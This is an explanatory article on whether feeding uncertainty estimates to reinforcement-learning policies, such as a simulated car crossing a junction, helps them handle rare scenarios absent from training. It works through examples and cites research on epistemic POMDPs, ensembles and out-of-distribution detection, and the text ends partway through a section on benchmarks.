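# Giving reinforcement-learning policies access to uncertainty: does it improve generalisation to held-out rare scenarios?

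## Policies, simulators and rare scenarios

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and shifts towards the actions that scored well. Researchers have applied it to games, robots and road vehicles. One known weakness is that the trained program always produces an action, even in a situation unlike any in its training. For example, a program trained only on motorways will still accelerate and brake at a crossroads, though probably not well.

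One proposed remedy is to give the policy an estimate of uncertainty as an input, alongside its speed and camera image, so that it can learn to act differently when the estimate is high. It is an open question whether this makes the policy safer in rare situations missing from its training, and whether it adds anything that a more accurate simulator would not.

### A driving agent at a junction

In *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections*, Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg (2020) simulate a car crossing a junction. The car approaches at 10 metres per second while up to four other vehicles use the crossing road. Four times a second, it chooses one of six actions: "take way" (drive as if the road were empty), "give way", or follow one of the four other cars. It receives a reward of +1 for reaching the far side and −1 for a collision, with small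 deductions for jerky driving along the way. Each run, called an *episode*, lasts at most 20 seconds, and the *success rate* is the share of episodes in which the car gets across in time.

The *policy* is the learned rule that turns what the car observes into an action. It is written π(a|o), the probability of action a given observation o. Here o contains distances, speeds and accelerations but not the other drivers' intentions, so two identical observations can lead to different outcomes.

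Training adjusts the policy to raise its expected *return*, the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and the discount γ (0.99 in this case) makes later rewards count slightly less. If we ignore discounting and jerk, a policy that crosses in 99 episodes out of 100 and collides in the other one has an average return of 0.98. A more hesitant policy that never collides but runs out of time in three episodes out of 100 has an average of 0.97. Training on expected return therefore favours the policy that collides, because a rare collision lowers the average only slightly, even though it is a *catastrophic failure*, an outcome that nothing later in the episode can undo.

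### Simulators and world models

Learning to drive by trial and error on a public road would be dangerous. Reinforcement learning also needs a great deal of random exploration, which is why it usually takes place in a simulator, as Rigter (2022) points out in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. Somebody then has to decide what the simulator contains. Hoel and colleagues gave the other vehicles preferred speeds between 8 and 12 metres per second, and made a quarter of them stop at the junction while the rest drove on regardless of what the learning car did. Their simulated junction had no speeding drivers during training, although real junctions do.

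A *world model* is a neural network that learns from recorded experience to predict what will happen next, instead of following hand-written rules. A policy can train inside those predictions. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving*, a 2026 survey of such models, describes collisions and near-misses as exceedingly sparse in real driving logs, so a model fitted to ordinary traffic can fail on those events.

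In a *calibrated simulator*, outcomes, including hazards, occur about as often as they do in the real environment. "Calibration" often means something weaker. For traffic engineers, it means adjusting a simulator's parameters until flows, speeds and travel times match measurements from real roads. A simulator could meet that standard and still never produce a crash. *The Calibration Illusion in Traffic Microsimulation* (Hickert, Samaei and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that collecting the data for a single environment, building the model and calibrating it takes 180 to 4,500 working hours.

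Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, aim for the stricter standard because they want to estimate a vehicle's real crash rate from simulated traffic. Crashes are so rare that a faithful simulator would spend most of its running time without one, so they make dangerous events more frequent and then reweight the results to correct for the change, a technique called importance sampling. The traffic generator in *RADE* (2025) goes further and takes the desired level of risk as an input. The frequency of hazards in a simulator is therefore a setting that someone can get wrong.

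### Training on some situations, testing on others

The usual formal model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and the rewards. To represent unfamiliar situations, researchers add a *context*, which changes only between episodes. At the junction, the context might include the road layout, the weather and how fast local drivers go. In this contextual Markov decision process, the policy trains on one set of contexts, and the test measures its return on another. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) uses this set-up to build the epistemic POMDP, which models an agent that is unsure which environment it is in.

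Generalisation has to be judged first on test performance, and only then on the drop in return between training and test. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a policy acting at random is likely to show no drop, because it performs equally badly in both.

### What counts as a held-out rare scenario

A *held-out rare scenario* is a type of situation that is uncommon in deployment and absent from training. Rarity alone makes learning hard. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, estimate that safety-critical events occur in around one in a million samples. At human levels of safety, recording one fatality would take about 100 million miles of driving.

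They also show that this rarity makes training noisier. Let ρ be the share of samples that carry useful information about safety. Under a simplifying assumption, an estimate of how to adjust the policy from all the data has at least 1/ρ times the variance of an estimate that uses only the informative samples. If ρ is one in a million, the variance is at least a million times higher, and the noise hides the useful signal. The policy therefore learns little from rare scenarios in the training set, and nothing from held-out ones, because it never trains on them.

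However, *SAIL* (2026), a paper on predicting the movements of road users, notes that the field has no consistent definition of "long-tail" cases and that defining them by frequency alone misses critical ones. Some rare cases also matter little, such as a car with a canoe on its roof. The driving dataset *nuReasoning* (2026) has categories for scenarios that matter more, such as animals, debris on the road, work zones and emergency vehicles.

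Studies that report success on "unseen scenarios" may mean any of three quite different things.

The mildest test uses a *new sample from a familiar type*. The other cars drive at 8.7 and 11.3 metres per second, from starting points that no training episode used, but everything lies within the trained ranges. Similarly, in Procgen, a set of video games much used in this research, the policy trains on 200 generated levels and is tested on the full range of levels. This kind of test detects memorisation, but it does not hold out a type by the definition above.

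A *rare combination of familiar parts* is more demanding. For example, training might include wet roads with a clear view, and dry roads where a parked lorry hides the crossing traffic, but never a wet road and a lorry together. Kirk and colleagues call this combinatorial interpolation. In *LongComp*, Stoler, Francis and Oh (2025) build such tests from recorded traffic. They sort each road user's own circumstances into 11 groups and the behaviour of nearby road users into another 11, then withhold certain pairs from training. They call the test "closed-world" when both groups in a withheld pair appear elsewhere in training, and "open-world" when at least one does not.

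That open-world case leads to the *type never seen*. Suppose a car approaches the junction at 20 metres per second, when nothing in training exceeded 12. It covers the last 50 metres in 2.5 seconds, where the fastest familiar car needs more than four, so a gap that looks safe is too short. Another example is a horse standing in the road. A policy might extrapolate from familiar speeds to a higher one, but a horse is a new category, which Kirk and colleagues rank as harder still. They argue that, with standard methods, there is no reason to expect correct behaviour at wholly unseen values. If an uncertainty input helps in any scenario, it should help in these.

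### Two kinds of uncertainty

In the parked lorry example, a car has emerged from behind the lorry in three of ten approaches. The best guess for the next approach is 30%, but with so few approaches, the standard error of that guess is about 14 percentage points. This doubt about the true rate is *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and which more data could reduce. After 10,000 approaches and 3,000 cars, the standard error is under half a point, but the next approach still has a 30% chance of a car. That remaining doubt is *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world and remains however much data is collected.

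The border between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends partly on what the car can observe. A mirror opposite the lorry would let it see part of what was otherwise a gamble, and *JUCAL* (2026), on calibrating classifiers, makes the same point about measuring extra features. More data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty either, as Young (2026) proves with a coin example in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. All the training examples come from one place, where the outcomes are fair coin flips, but the question concerns another place, where a hidden bit fixes the outcome. A billion more flips leave the uncertainty at exactly one bit, while a single observation from the other place removes it. Similarly, a million more approaches in traffic at 8 to 12 metres per second may be useless for learning about drivers who do 20. When a scenario is held out, the experimenter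 has withheld the data that would reduce the policy's uncertainty about it.

A common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is *ensemble disagreement*, which involves training several models separately and measuring the spread of their predictions. Suppose five models predict the chance of a safe crossing. They give 0.88, 0.90, 0.91, 0.89 and 0.92 for a familiar situation, and 0.20, 0.95, 0.60, 0.85 and 0.40 for an odd one. Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, define the estimate as the average squared distance from the mean prediction, which is 0.0002 for the familiar situation and 0.077 for the odd one. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds that researchers use "epistemic" for several distinct mathematical quantities, so uncertainty inputs in different studies may not measure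 the same thing.

*Calibration* of an estimate, as opposed to a simulator, means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019) argue in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* that world models should have this property. If a model gives each of 200 crossings a 90% chance of being safe, about 180 should turn out safe; if only 150 do, the model is overconfident.

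However, a model can be well calibrated on average and still fail in rare scenarios. If ten out of 1,000 crossings involve a speeding car and end in a collision, a model that rates every crossing as 99% safe is perfectly calibrated over the whole set, but it doesn't distinguish the ten dangerous crossings from the rest.

### Giving the estimate to the policy, and four other uses

*Uncertainty conditioning* means giving the policy an uncertainty estimate u as an extra input during training and use, so that π(a|o) becomes π(a|o,u). The same policy trained without that input is the *unconditioned policy*. In *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?*, Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues (2025) apply this definition literally. Their policy receives 100 numbers representing a bird's-eye image of the road, six for quantities such as speed and braking, and four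 that encode which vehicles, if any, are missing from the image. The policy learns any response to those last four numbers from reward, not from programmed rules.

The input can also be ensemble disagreement, or a running average with a running measure of its reliability, as in *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026). Another option is a *belief*, a set of weights over possible environments that the agent revises as it observes what happens. For example, a belief might start at 95% "ordinary drivers" and 5% "speeding drivers". If the agent then sees a car cover five metres in a quarter of a second, and that is 50 times more likely with speeding drivers than with ordinary ones, the weight on speeding drivers rises to about 72%.

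Authors also call methods "uncertainty-aware" when the policy never receives u as an input. One such method subtracts a penalty from the reward during training, replacing r with r − λu, where λ sets the penalty's severity. This produces *conservatism*, a preference for actions whose outcomes are well known or whose worst outcomes are mild. The policy learns to avoid actions that were uncertain in training, but it receives no estimate of the current uncertainty at the junction.

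Another approach leaves the policy unchanged but overrides it when uncertainty is high. For each action, Hoel and colleagues compute the spread among ten networks' outputs relative to their mean. When this exceeds 0.2 for every action, a fixed rule makes the car give way and lets it brake up to twice as hard as usual. The designer chose this response in advance, whereas a policy conditioned on uncertainty would have to learn its own. It might learn to creep forward for a better view, or it might learn a bad response.

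Uncertainty estimates can also guide training. Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021), in *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, suggest concentrating training on situations where estimated uncertainty is high. This changes what the policy experiences, but the trained policy may not receive uncertainty as an input.

The last option is to calibrate the simulator. This changes the training environment and need not involve u, although a high u on a real road can indicate a situation that the simulator lacks. Calibration differs from domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's settings widely without trying to match real frequencies.

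### The four-cell comparison

Conditioning and simulator calibration are two ways to address the same problem, and a developer could use either or both. Separating their effects requires four policies: one with neither method, one with each method alone, and one with both. The policies must be otherwise identical and tested on the same held-out scenarios.

| | Without the uncertainty input | With the uncertainty input |
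|---|---|---|
| Ordinary simulator | A | B |
| Calibrated simulator | C | D |

Comparing B with A shows the effect of the input in the ordinary simulator, and comparing D with C shows its effect in the calibrated one. The two effects can differ a great deal. In an invented example, A has 20 collisions per 100 held-out episodes, B has 12, C has 10 and D has 9. A study that trained only A and B would find that the input prevents eight collisions, but it prevents only one if the simulator is already calibrated. If D had 2 collisions instead of 9, the input would prevent eight in both simulators, and the case for using it alongside calibration would be strong.

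These cells differ from the four conditions in Grabowsky and colleagues' study, which combine correct or faulty perception with informed or uninformed policies within one simulator.

The bottom row is awkward because a simulator that matched reality in every respect would contain speeding drivers at their true frequency, so a car at 20 metres per second would no longer be held out. To keep it held out, the experimenter has to delete the held-out type from both simulators and calibrate everything else. Calibration can then help only indirectly, for example by getting the frequency of late braking or blocked views right. Leaving the speeding drivers in is also a legitimate experiment, but it tests whether an uncertainty input can make up for a scenario that the ordinary simulator left out.

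## Why access to uncertainty could change what a policy does

In principle, a policy can achieve the same best return with or without an uncertainty input computed from its observation. Suppose u is the disagreement among five networks that read the observation o. Once the networks are trained, u depends only on o, so u = g(o) for some fixed function g. For every policy π(a|o,u) that receives u, there is a policy π′(a|o) = π(a|o,g(o)) that doesn't receive it but takes the same actions with the same probabilities. The second policy has to compute g itself, but a large enough neural network can approximate it.

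Processing an observation can lose information about, say, an approaching car, but it can't add any. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) sets out the general principle, called the data processing inequality. If X is what an agent observes, Y is something it has to predict, and t is any computation on X, then I(t(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y), where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

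A policy with memory could do the same for estimates that depend on the past. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) considers agents with noisy or blocked sensors and agents whose environment changes without notice. It points out that memory-based networks are, in principle, general enough to handle all of these cases.

The objection is correct about what the best policy could achieve, but it does not establish that u is a function of the policy's inputs or that training would lead a policy to compute u.

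### What the input can add

The most direct reason is that the uncertainty signal u may contain information the observation lacks. In one of their conditions, Grabowsky and colleagues erase the nearest car ahead from the policy's image of the road. The resulting image is identical to one in which that car did not exist, so no computation on a single image can distinguish the two cases, but their flag for missing vehicles can. On a real car, a self-check that detects a dirty camera lens would provide the same kind of information, though less reliably than their flag, which is always right.

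A belief can also preserve evidence from past observations. If a car speeds across the junction and leaves the scene, a policy that sees only the present has no record of it, but a belief in "speeding drivers" that has risen from 5% to 72% retains the evidence. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard result that when one observation does not reveal the full state, the best action depends on the whole history or, equivalently, on the belief. Exact beliefs require too much computation in practice, so policies with memory learn their own summary of the history instead. A belief input should therefore help most when the policy has no memory, and may add little when the policy has already learned a good summary.

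Ensemble disagreement can be computed without an extra sensor or any history, so the objection applies to it directly. It can reflect the training data, because the networks should agree where they had many examples and disagree where they had few. For example, suppose fog is uncommon in training, the networks disagree about it, and crashes are frequent in it. An unconditioned policy learns to slow down in fog, while a policy conditioned on u may learn to slow down when u is high. Both earn the same return in training, because fog and high u coincide there.

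Suppose a car approaches at 20 metres per second in clear weather. If the networks disagree about this too, the conditioned policy slows, while the unconditioned policy goes because there is no fog. The unconditioned network could have computed g, but nothing in its training favoured that over the simpler rule about fog. The conditioned policy might also have learned the fog rule, in which case the uncertainty input would make no difference. The objection compares the best possible returns, so it doesn't settle what happens in held-out scenarios, where behaviour depends on which of many equally good policies training happens to produce.

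### Information that is hard to extract

An input can also help by making a useful distinction easier to learn. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with encrypted messages. By the usual measure of information, an encrypted message reveals as much about its topic as the plain text does, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but a realistic reader learns almost nothing from it. They therefore define usable information as how much an input can improve the predictions of a limited family of models. Decrypting a message increases its usable information, even though decryption is only a computation on the message.

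*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case using AlphaZero, which learned superhuman play from the rules of its games and no human data. The rules and the learning algorithm both have short descriptions, so standard information theory implies that the trained program contains almost no information. Finzi and colleagues consider this plainly wrong for any observer with limited computing power.

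An experiment in *Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the effect can be. A small neural network had to learn whether the number of ones among 12 particular bits of a 25-bit string was odd or even, without being told which 12 mattered. One label in ten was wrong. The network failed when given only the bits. The researchers then added 11 hints, each giving the running answer after one more of the relevant bits, and the network learned the task. They removed the hints one at a time during training, and the network could eventually answer without them.

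Every hint was computed from the bits, so by the data processing inequality the hints added no information. However, the researchers had to know which 12 bits were relevant to write the hints, and no developer has that kind of knowledge about unfamiliar hazards. *Can Increasing Input Dimensionality Improve Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Ota, Oiki and colleagues, 2020) reports a more ordinary case, in which simulated robots received extra features from a network learning to predict the next observation. The robots learned more from the same amount of experience. Those features were not uncertainty estimates, so the result only makes it plausible that u could help in the same way.

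### What training has to contain

A policy learns how to respond to u from reward, so high values of u must occur during training and be followed by worse outcomes.

If u stays at zero throughout training, the policy learns nothing about it. Training updates the weights on an input in proportion to the input's value, so the weights on an input that is always zero usually keep their random starting values. If u then jumps to 1 on a real road, the car might brake or accelerate. Because a flag that never changes is uninformative, Grabowsky and colleagues used the combination of flag and correct perception only for testing.

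The value of u can also be high when the policy has no reason to act differently. The networks may disagree about a car with a canoe on its roof, although it is as easy to avoid as any other car. If most high values in training come from harmless oddities like this, the policy learns to ignore u and will still ignore it when a horse appears. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* advises researchers to treat a model's uncertainty and its performance as separate, and to check one against the other with outside evidence.

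Ensemble disagreement poses a particular problem when the policy trains on the same episodes as the ensemble, because the networks learn to agree on those episodes and the policy rarely encounters high disagreement. A developer could train the ensemble on some episodes and the policy on others. *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues, 2022) takes a different approach. Its algorithm, APE-V, draws beliefs at random during training so that the policy practises responding to each.

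### A junction with a warning

An invented example shows how much the input can help when these conditions hold. A car at a junction can go or slow down. If it goes, it crashes when there is a hazard and succeeds otherwise. If it slows down, it succeeds in 60% of episodes and runs out of time in the rest. A warning is high in 10% of episodes and low in the others. There is a hazard in 20% of the episodes with a high warning and 0.1% of those with a low warning. The reward is 1 for a success, −C for a crash, and 0 for running out of time.

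If the chance of a hazard is h, the expected reward is (1 − h) − hC for going and 0.6 for slowing. Going is better when h is below 0.4/(1 + C), which is 3.6% for C = 10 and 1.9% for C = 20.

The unconditioned policy does not receive the warning, so its choice depends on the average hazard rate, 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 0.1% = 2.09%. This rate is below the threshold at C = 10, so the policy always goes, and above the threshold at C = 20, so it always slows. The conditioned policy can respond to the 20% and 0.1% rates separately. For both values of C, it slows when the warning is high and goes when it is low.

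| | Unconditioned policy | Conditioned policy |
|---|---|---|
| C = 10 | 97.9% success, 2.09% crashes | 95.9% success, 0.09% crashes |
| C = 20 | 60% success, no crashes | 95.9% success, 0.09% crashes |

So conditioning improves safety in one case and success in the other. At C = 20 it adds nine crashes per 10,000 episodes, so counting only crashes would make the input look harmful. The input makes no difference if C is below 1, where both policies always go, or above 399, where both always slow.

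The warning also makes the pattern easy to find. If the policy always went, about 20 crashes would occur in 1,000 episodes among the 100 with a high warning, and about one among the other 900. Without the warning, the policy would have to learn what those 20 crashes had in common.

Suppose the simulator's average hazard rate is 0.5% but the real rate is 2.09%. At C = 20, the unconditioned policy learns to go, and it crashes about four times as often on the road as it did in training. Calibrating the simulator corrects the average, so the policy learns to slow. But the policy still has to treat every episode alike, and it succeeds in only 60% of them. Calibration could help it tell dangerous episodes from safe ones only if the observation contained some other clue to the hazard.

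A conditioned policy also depends on the simulator. If a hazard follows a high warning in 2% of simulated episodes instead of 20%, at C = 10 the policy learns to go regardless of the warning. A developer who relies on the warning therefore needs a simulator that accurately reproduces how often hazards follow high and low warnings, as well as the overall hazard rate.

So far, the training and test episodes have been of the same type. Suppose that a held-out scenario has a hazard rate of 20% and that the warning is high in a fraction f of its episodes. If the warning is equally likely with and without a hazard, the conditioned policy crashes in 0.2(1 − f) of episodes. The crash rate is then 2% if f is 0.9, 10% if f is 0.5, and 18% if f is 0.1, as it was in training.

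At C = 10, the unconditioned policy always goes and crashes in 20% of these episodes, so the conditioned policy is safer whenever f is above zero. At C = 20, the unconditioned policy always slows and never crashes, but the conditioned policy has learned to go when the warning is low, so it sometimes crashes unless f is 1. Using the warning removes unnecessary caution in familiar traffic, but also caution that would have helped in scenarios the warning misses. Only experiments can establish how large f is for real uncertainty estimates.

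### When the environment itself is uncertain

In the junction example, the warning's reliability was known and fixed. The epistemic POMDP of Ghosh and colleagues covers the harder case, in which the agent is unsure how the environment works. In a POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process), the agent cannot see the full state.

The construction starts with a prior P(M), which gives a weight to every environment M that might be the real one. Bayes' rule combines this prior with evidence D from the training contexts to give a posterior P(M|D), which puts more weight on environments that fit the evidence. Each episode takes place throughout in one environment sampled from the posterior. The full state is the pair (M, s), where s is the agent's situation, but the agent observes only s.

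Nobody has to build this process. It is a way of describing the agent's position at test time, when several environments are consistent with its training. Proposition 5.1 in the paper makes the link exact. If the true environment is itself a draw from the prior, a policy's expected test return, given the training evidence, equals its return in the epistemic POMDP:

J_po(π) = E[J_M(π) | D]

Here J_M(π) is the return of policy π in environment M. Both sides average the same returns over the same posterior, so the best policy in the epistemic POMDP is also the one that generalises best on average.

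Uncertainty can affect which action is best even when every environment is fully visible. Ghosh and colleagues imagine a robot zookeeper that must find the otters. It can peek through the enclosure windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a map that marks the right enclosure. It learns to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so training favours the map. In a new zoo, the map still shows where the otters are, but the robot may misread it. If it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it would do better to peek.

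An uncertainty input could help the robot decide when to peek. Suppose that several map readers agree on 70% of new maps, and that the robot reads 99% of those correctly but only 60% of the rest. Always relying on the map would succeed in 87% of zoos, and always peeking would succeed in 95%. Peeking only when the readers disagree would succeed in 98%. But the robot would not learn this rule in its training zoos, where the map is always right. It would have to practise in zoos whose maps the readers had not trained on.

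### Guessing the same picture repeatedly

Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea on a task similar to ordinary image classification. The agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and guesses which of ten labels applies. A correct guess ends the episode with no penalty. After a wrong guess, the agent loses one point and guesses again at the same picture, up to 20 times. They trained the agent on 10,000 pictures and tested it on new ones.

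The researchers trained a policy with DQN, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action and picks the one with the highest value. They gave it every possible guess for every training picture in advance, to rule out poor exploration as the cause of a bad result. On a new picture, the policy either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong guess until time ran out. Two alternatives did better on new pictures, although all three performed equally well in training. One followed DQN for the first guess and then guessed at random. The other used process of elimination, starting with the label that a classifier rated most likely and moving down the list. The researchers wrote the elimination rule by hand, so the experiment shows that the rule generalises better than DQN, but not that reinforcement learning would find it.

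Suppose a picture has a 90% probability of being a shirt and a 10% probability of being a coat. With the limit of 20, the expected number of wrong guesses is as follows.

| Strategy | Expected wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Always guess shirt | 2.0 |
| Guess each label half the time | 1.0 |
| Guess shirt 90% of the time | 0.89 |
| Guess shirt 75% of the time | 0.60 |
| Guess shirt, then coat | 0.1 |

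Process of elimination is the best strategy, but it requires memory, because the agent must know what it has already tried. An agent without memory has to choose at random with fixed probabilities. If it guesses label y with probability π(y), it makes 1/π(y) − 1 wrong guesses on average when y is correct. Let p(y) be the probability that y is correct. To make as few wrong guesses as possible on average, the agent must minimise the sum of p(y)/π(y) over all labels, with the probabilities π(y) adding up to one. When there is no discounting and no time limit, the sum is smallest when π(y) is proportional to the square root of p(y). If two labels have a 90% and a 10% chance of being correct, the square roots are in the ratio three to one, so the agent guesses the first label 75% of the time and the second 25% of the time.

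The distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty matters in this task because the agent can guess repeatedly. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) notes that the source of the uncertainty might be irrelevant to an agent that has to make a decision, and that is true of a single guess, where shirt is the best choice either way. If the label were redrawn at random before each guess, a wrong guess would reveal nothing, and always guessing shirt would be best, with 0.11 wrong guesses on average. When the label is fixed but unknown, always guessing shirt is the worst strategy in the table.

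Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Markovian*, apply similar reasoning to language models that work through problems step by step. In their proof, the agent searches a branching tree for the one correct answer. With four equally likely answers, a policy that always picks the same one succeeds a quarter of the time, while a policy that eliminates failed answers always succeeds. The gap grows exponentially with the depth of the tree. They assume the agent sees a reward showing whether each answer was right, but note that this reward is unavailable at test time.

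Driving poses an additional problem because a crash ends the episode, so the policy can't try gaps one by one to find out which are safe. It can only gather information before it commits to a gap, for example by approaching slowly or watching a few vehicles pass.

### Why the best policy in training can fail

Ghosh and colleagues prove that a policy with the highest possible return in training can generalise very badly, even if it is optimal in almost every environment that fits the evidence. Their proof uses an agent that can "stay", which earns nothing, or "switch", which earns 1 per step in most environments but loses c in a small fraction ε of them. If ε is 1% and c is 199, always switching is optimal with 99% probability, yet it loses one point per step on average. Acting at random loses half a point, and always staying loses nothing.

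When an agent doesn't know which environment it is in, its best action may even be one that is suboptimal in every environment. Suppose environments A and B are equally likely. "Left" earns 1 in A and loses 2 in B, "right" does the opposite, and "stay" earns nothing in either. The best policy for each environment never stays. But an agent that doesn't know its environment loses half a point on average by going left or right, so without memory it should always stay. No mixture of the best policies for A and B can produce this behaviour. Edging forward to see past a parked lorry is similar, because a driver who already knew what was behind it would cross or wait.

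The best memoryless policy for the pictures guessed at random, but adding general-purpose randomness to a policy does not always help. *Entropy regularisation*, a common technique, rewards a policy for being unpredictable. Ghosh and colleagues find that it is optimal in certain goal-reaching tasks under one specific posterior, but that it can fail badly elsewhere.

Their counterexample is a branching tree in which the agent makes n left-or-right choices. The goal is at the far left of the bottom row in one environment and at the far right in the other, and the two environments are equally likely. The best memoryless policy picks a side at random at the top and then keeps going in the same direction, so half of its attempts reach the goal. If a policy does the same but has a 10% chance of turning the wrong way at each later step, 19% of its attempts succeed when n is 10, and about 2% when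 n is 30. A policy that always goes left never finds the goal on the right.

The agent needs to be random where it is uncertain and decisive everywhere else. In a maze, for example, it might act deterministically when the layout resembles those it trained on and explore at random when it is less confident. It could choose between the two if its input included a measure of its confidence.

However, none of these theorems requires the policy to receive an uncertainty estimate as input. The best policy for the tree chooses at random at the top because its training took both environments into account, and it receives no such estimate. Ghosh and colleagues' algorithm, LEEP, also works without one. The theory shows that behaviour should reflect epistemic uncertainty, and uncertainty conditioning is one way to achieve that, alongside memory and training on many plausible environments.

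### Environments that the prior omits

Proposition 5.1 assumes a *well-specified prior*, meaning that the true environment is a draw from P(M). Nobody has such a prior for road traffic. A prior can, for example, include a type of environment but give it the wrong weight. If speeding drivers get too little weight, the best policy in the epistemic POMDP accepts gaps that it should refuse, just like a policy trained in a simulator with too few hazards. In this sense, calibrating a simulator is a way to correct the prior.

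Leaving a type out altogether is worse. Bayes' rule multiplies each environment's prior weight by how well it explains the evidence, so a weight of zero stays at zero whatever the agent sees. The equation in Proposition 5.1 then no longer holds, and a policy optimal in the epistemic POMDP has no guarantee in the omitted scenario.

Practical methods are likely to have this gap when a whole type of scenario is held out. LEEP approximates the posterior by resampling the training levels, so a type that is missing from those levels is also missing from the samples. Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues illustrate a similar limit with a driver who can take a main road or a shorter side street. An adaptive policy can try the side street and turn back if it runs into trouble. But if the data contain no trips on side streets, the researchers expect this policy to do no better than one that always takes the main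 road.

An agent can also become confident for the wrong reason. Suppose it considers only two hypotheses, that local drivers average 9 metres per second or that they average 11, each with a standard deviation of 1, and gives them equal weight. A car then appears at 20 metres per second. That speed is practically impossible under either hypothesis, but it is nearly 500 million times more likely under the second, so the agent becomes almost certain that the average is 11. If u measured how evenly the agent's belief was spread across the two hypotheses, it would drop to nearly zero as the speeding car arrived, and a policy that had learned to go when u was low would go.

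## Whether uncertainty estimates rise in unfamiliar scenarios

In the junction example, how much the warning helped in a held-out scenario depended on f, the fraction of episodes in which the warning was high. Researchers have measured something close to f by putting trained systems in situations absent from their training and checking whether the uncertainty estimate rises. The results range from almost perfect detection of these situations to an estimate that falls when the environment changes.

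### Computing the estimates

The networks in an ensemble start from different random weights, and often train on different random samples of the data. If M of them predict the next state as ŝ₁, …, ŝ_M, and s̄ is their average prediction, their disagreement is

u = (1/M) Σ ‖ŝₘ − s̄‖²

Suppose three networks predict how far an approaching car will travel in the next second. For a familiar car, they predict 9.8, 10.0 and 10.2 metres. The squared distances from the mean are 0.04, 0 and 0.04, so their average, u, is 0.027. For an unfamiliar vehicle, they predict 14, 17 and 20 metres, and u is 6. The developer has to train three networks instead of one, and the car has to run all three at every decision.

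*Monte Carlo dropout* needs only one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random set of a network's units at each step. To estimate uncertainty, the developer leaves dropout on after training, runs the network K times on the same input, and takes the variance of the K outputs. This saves training time compared with an ensemble, but not running time. A small demonstration in *Beyond Penalization* (2026) used five separately trained networks for the ensemble and 20 dropout passes for each combination of state and action. Charpentier and colleagues also note that dropout estimates provably do not converge as data accumulate, which is a weakness in a measure of missing knowledge.

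A third approach measures *distance to the training data*. The classic measure is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which is (x − μ)²/σ² for a single quantity with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If the cars in training averaged 10 metres per second with a standard deviation of 1, a car at 12 scores 4 and a car at 20 scores 100. For several quantities, the formula becomes (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ), where Σ is the covariance matrix, so an unusual combination of values can score highly even if each value is ordinary. The calculation takes little compute, but it treats the training data as one oval cloud, which real data may not resemble.

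Distance is especially attractive for *vision-language-action policies*, large pretrained networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Training a second one just to see whether it disagrees is expensive. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, instead measure distance inside a single trained policy. They record the policy's internal representation of each training situation, collectively Z, and score a new representation z by

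u(z) = 1 − k(z,Z)(K + λI)⁻¹k(Z,z)

Here k(z,z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖²/2ℓ²) measures similarity, K is the matrix of similarities among the training situations, ℓ sets the distance scale, and λ is a small constant. With one training situation, u reduces to 1 − k²/(1 + λ). If ℓ is 1 and λ is 0.001, u is 0.001 at the training situation, 0.63 at a distance of 1, and 0.9999 at a distance of 3. Adding training situations nearby lowers u.

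The policy needs no retraining, and its actions stay the same. Scoring 500 starting situations took 0.8 minutes of GPU time with a version that uses representations the policy already computes, 8.9 minutes with one that reads a late layer of the movement-generating part, and 38.8 minutes with a two-policy ensemble.

Another option is to have a model predict the next observation and set u to the size of its error once that observation arrives. This *observed prediction error* requires only one network and a subtraction, but it is available one step late. The junction car makes four decisions a second. A model that expects nothing faster than 12 metres per second predicts at most 3 metres of movement between decisions, but a car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 5 metres, so the error appears after a quarter of a second.

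### The early benchmarks

Most tests of these estimates report the *AUROC*, which is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar situation gets a higher uncertainty estimate than a randomly chosen familiar one. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means the estimate tends to be lower in unfamiliar situations.

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used three simple tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, controlling a pendulum, and playing Pong. They changed the physics or corrupted the images, and tested detection on versions that made the trained policy fail. When the pole was four times its usual length, ensembles scored 0.993 in the best of five trials and 0.883 on average. Their best score was 0.910 on Pong and only 0.619 on the pendulum.

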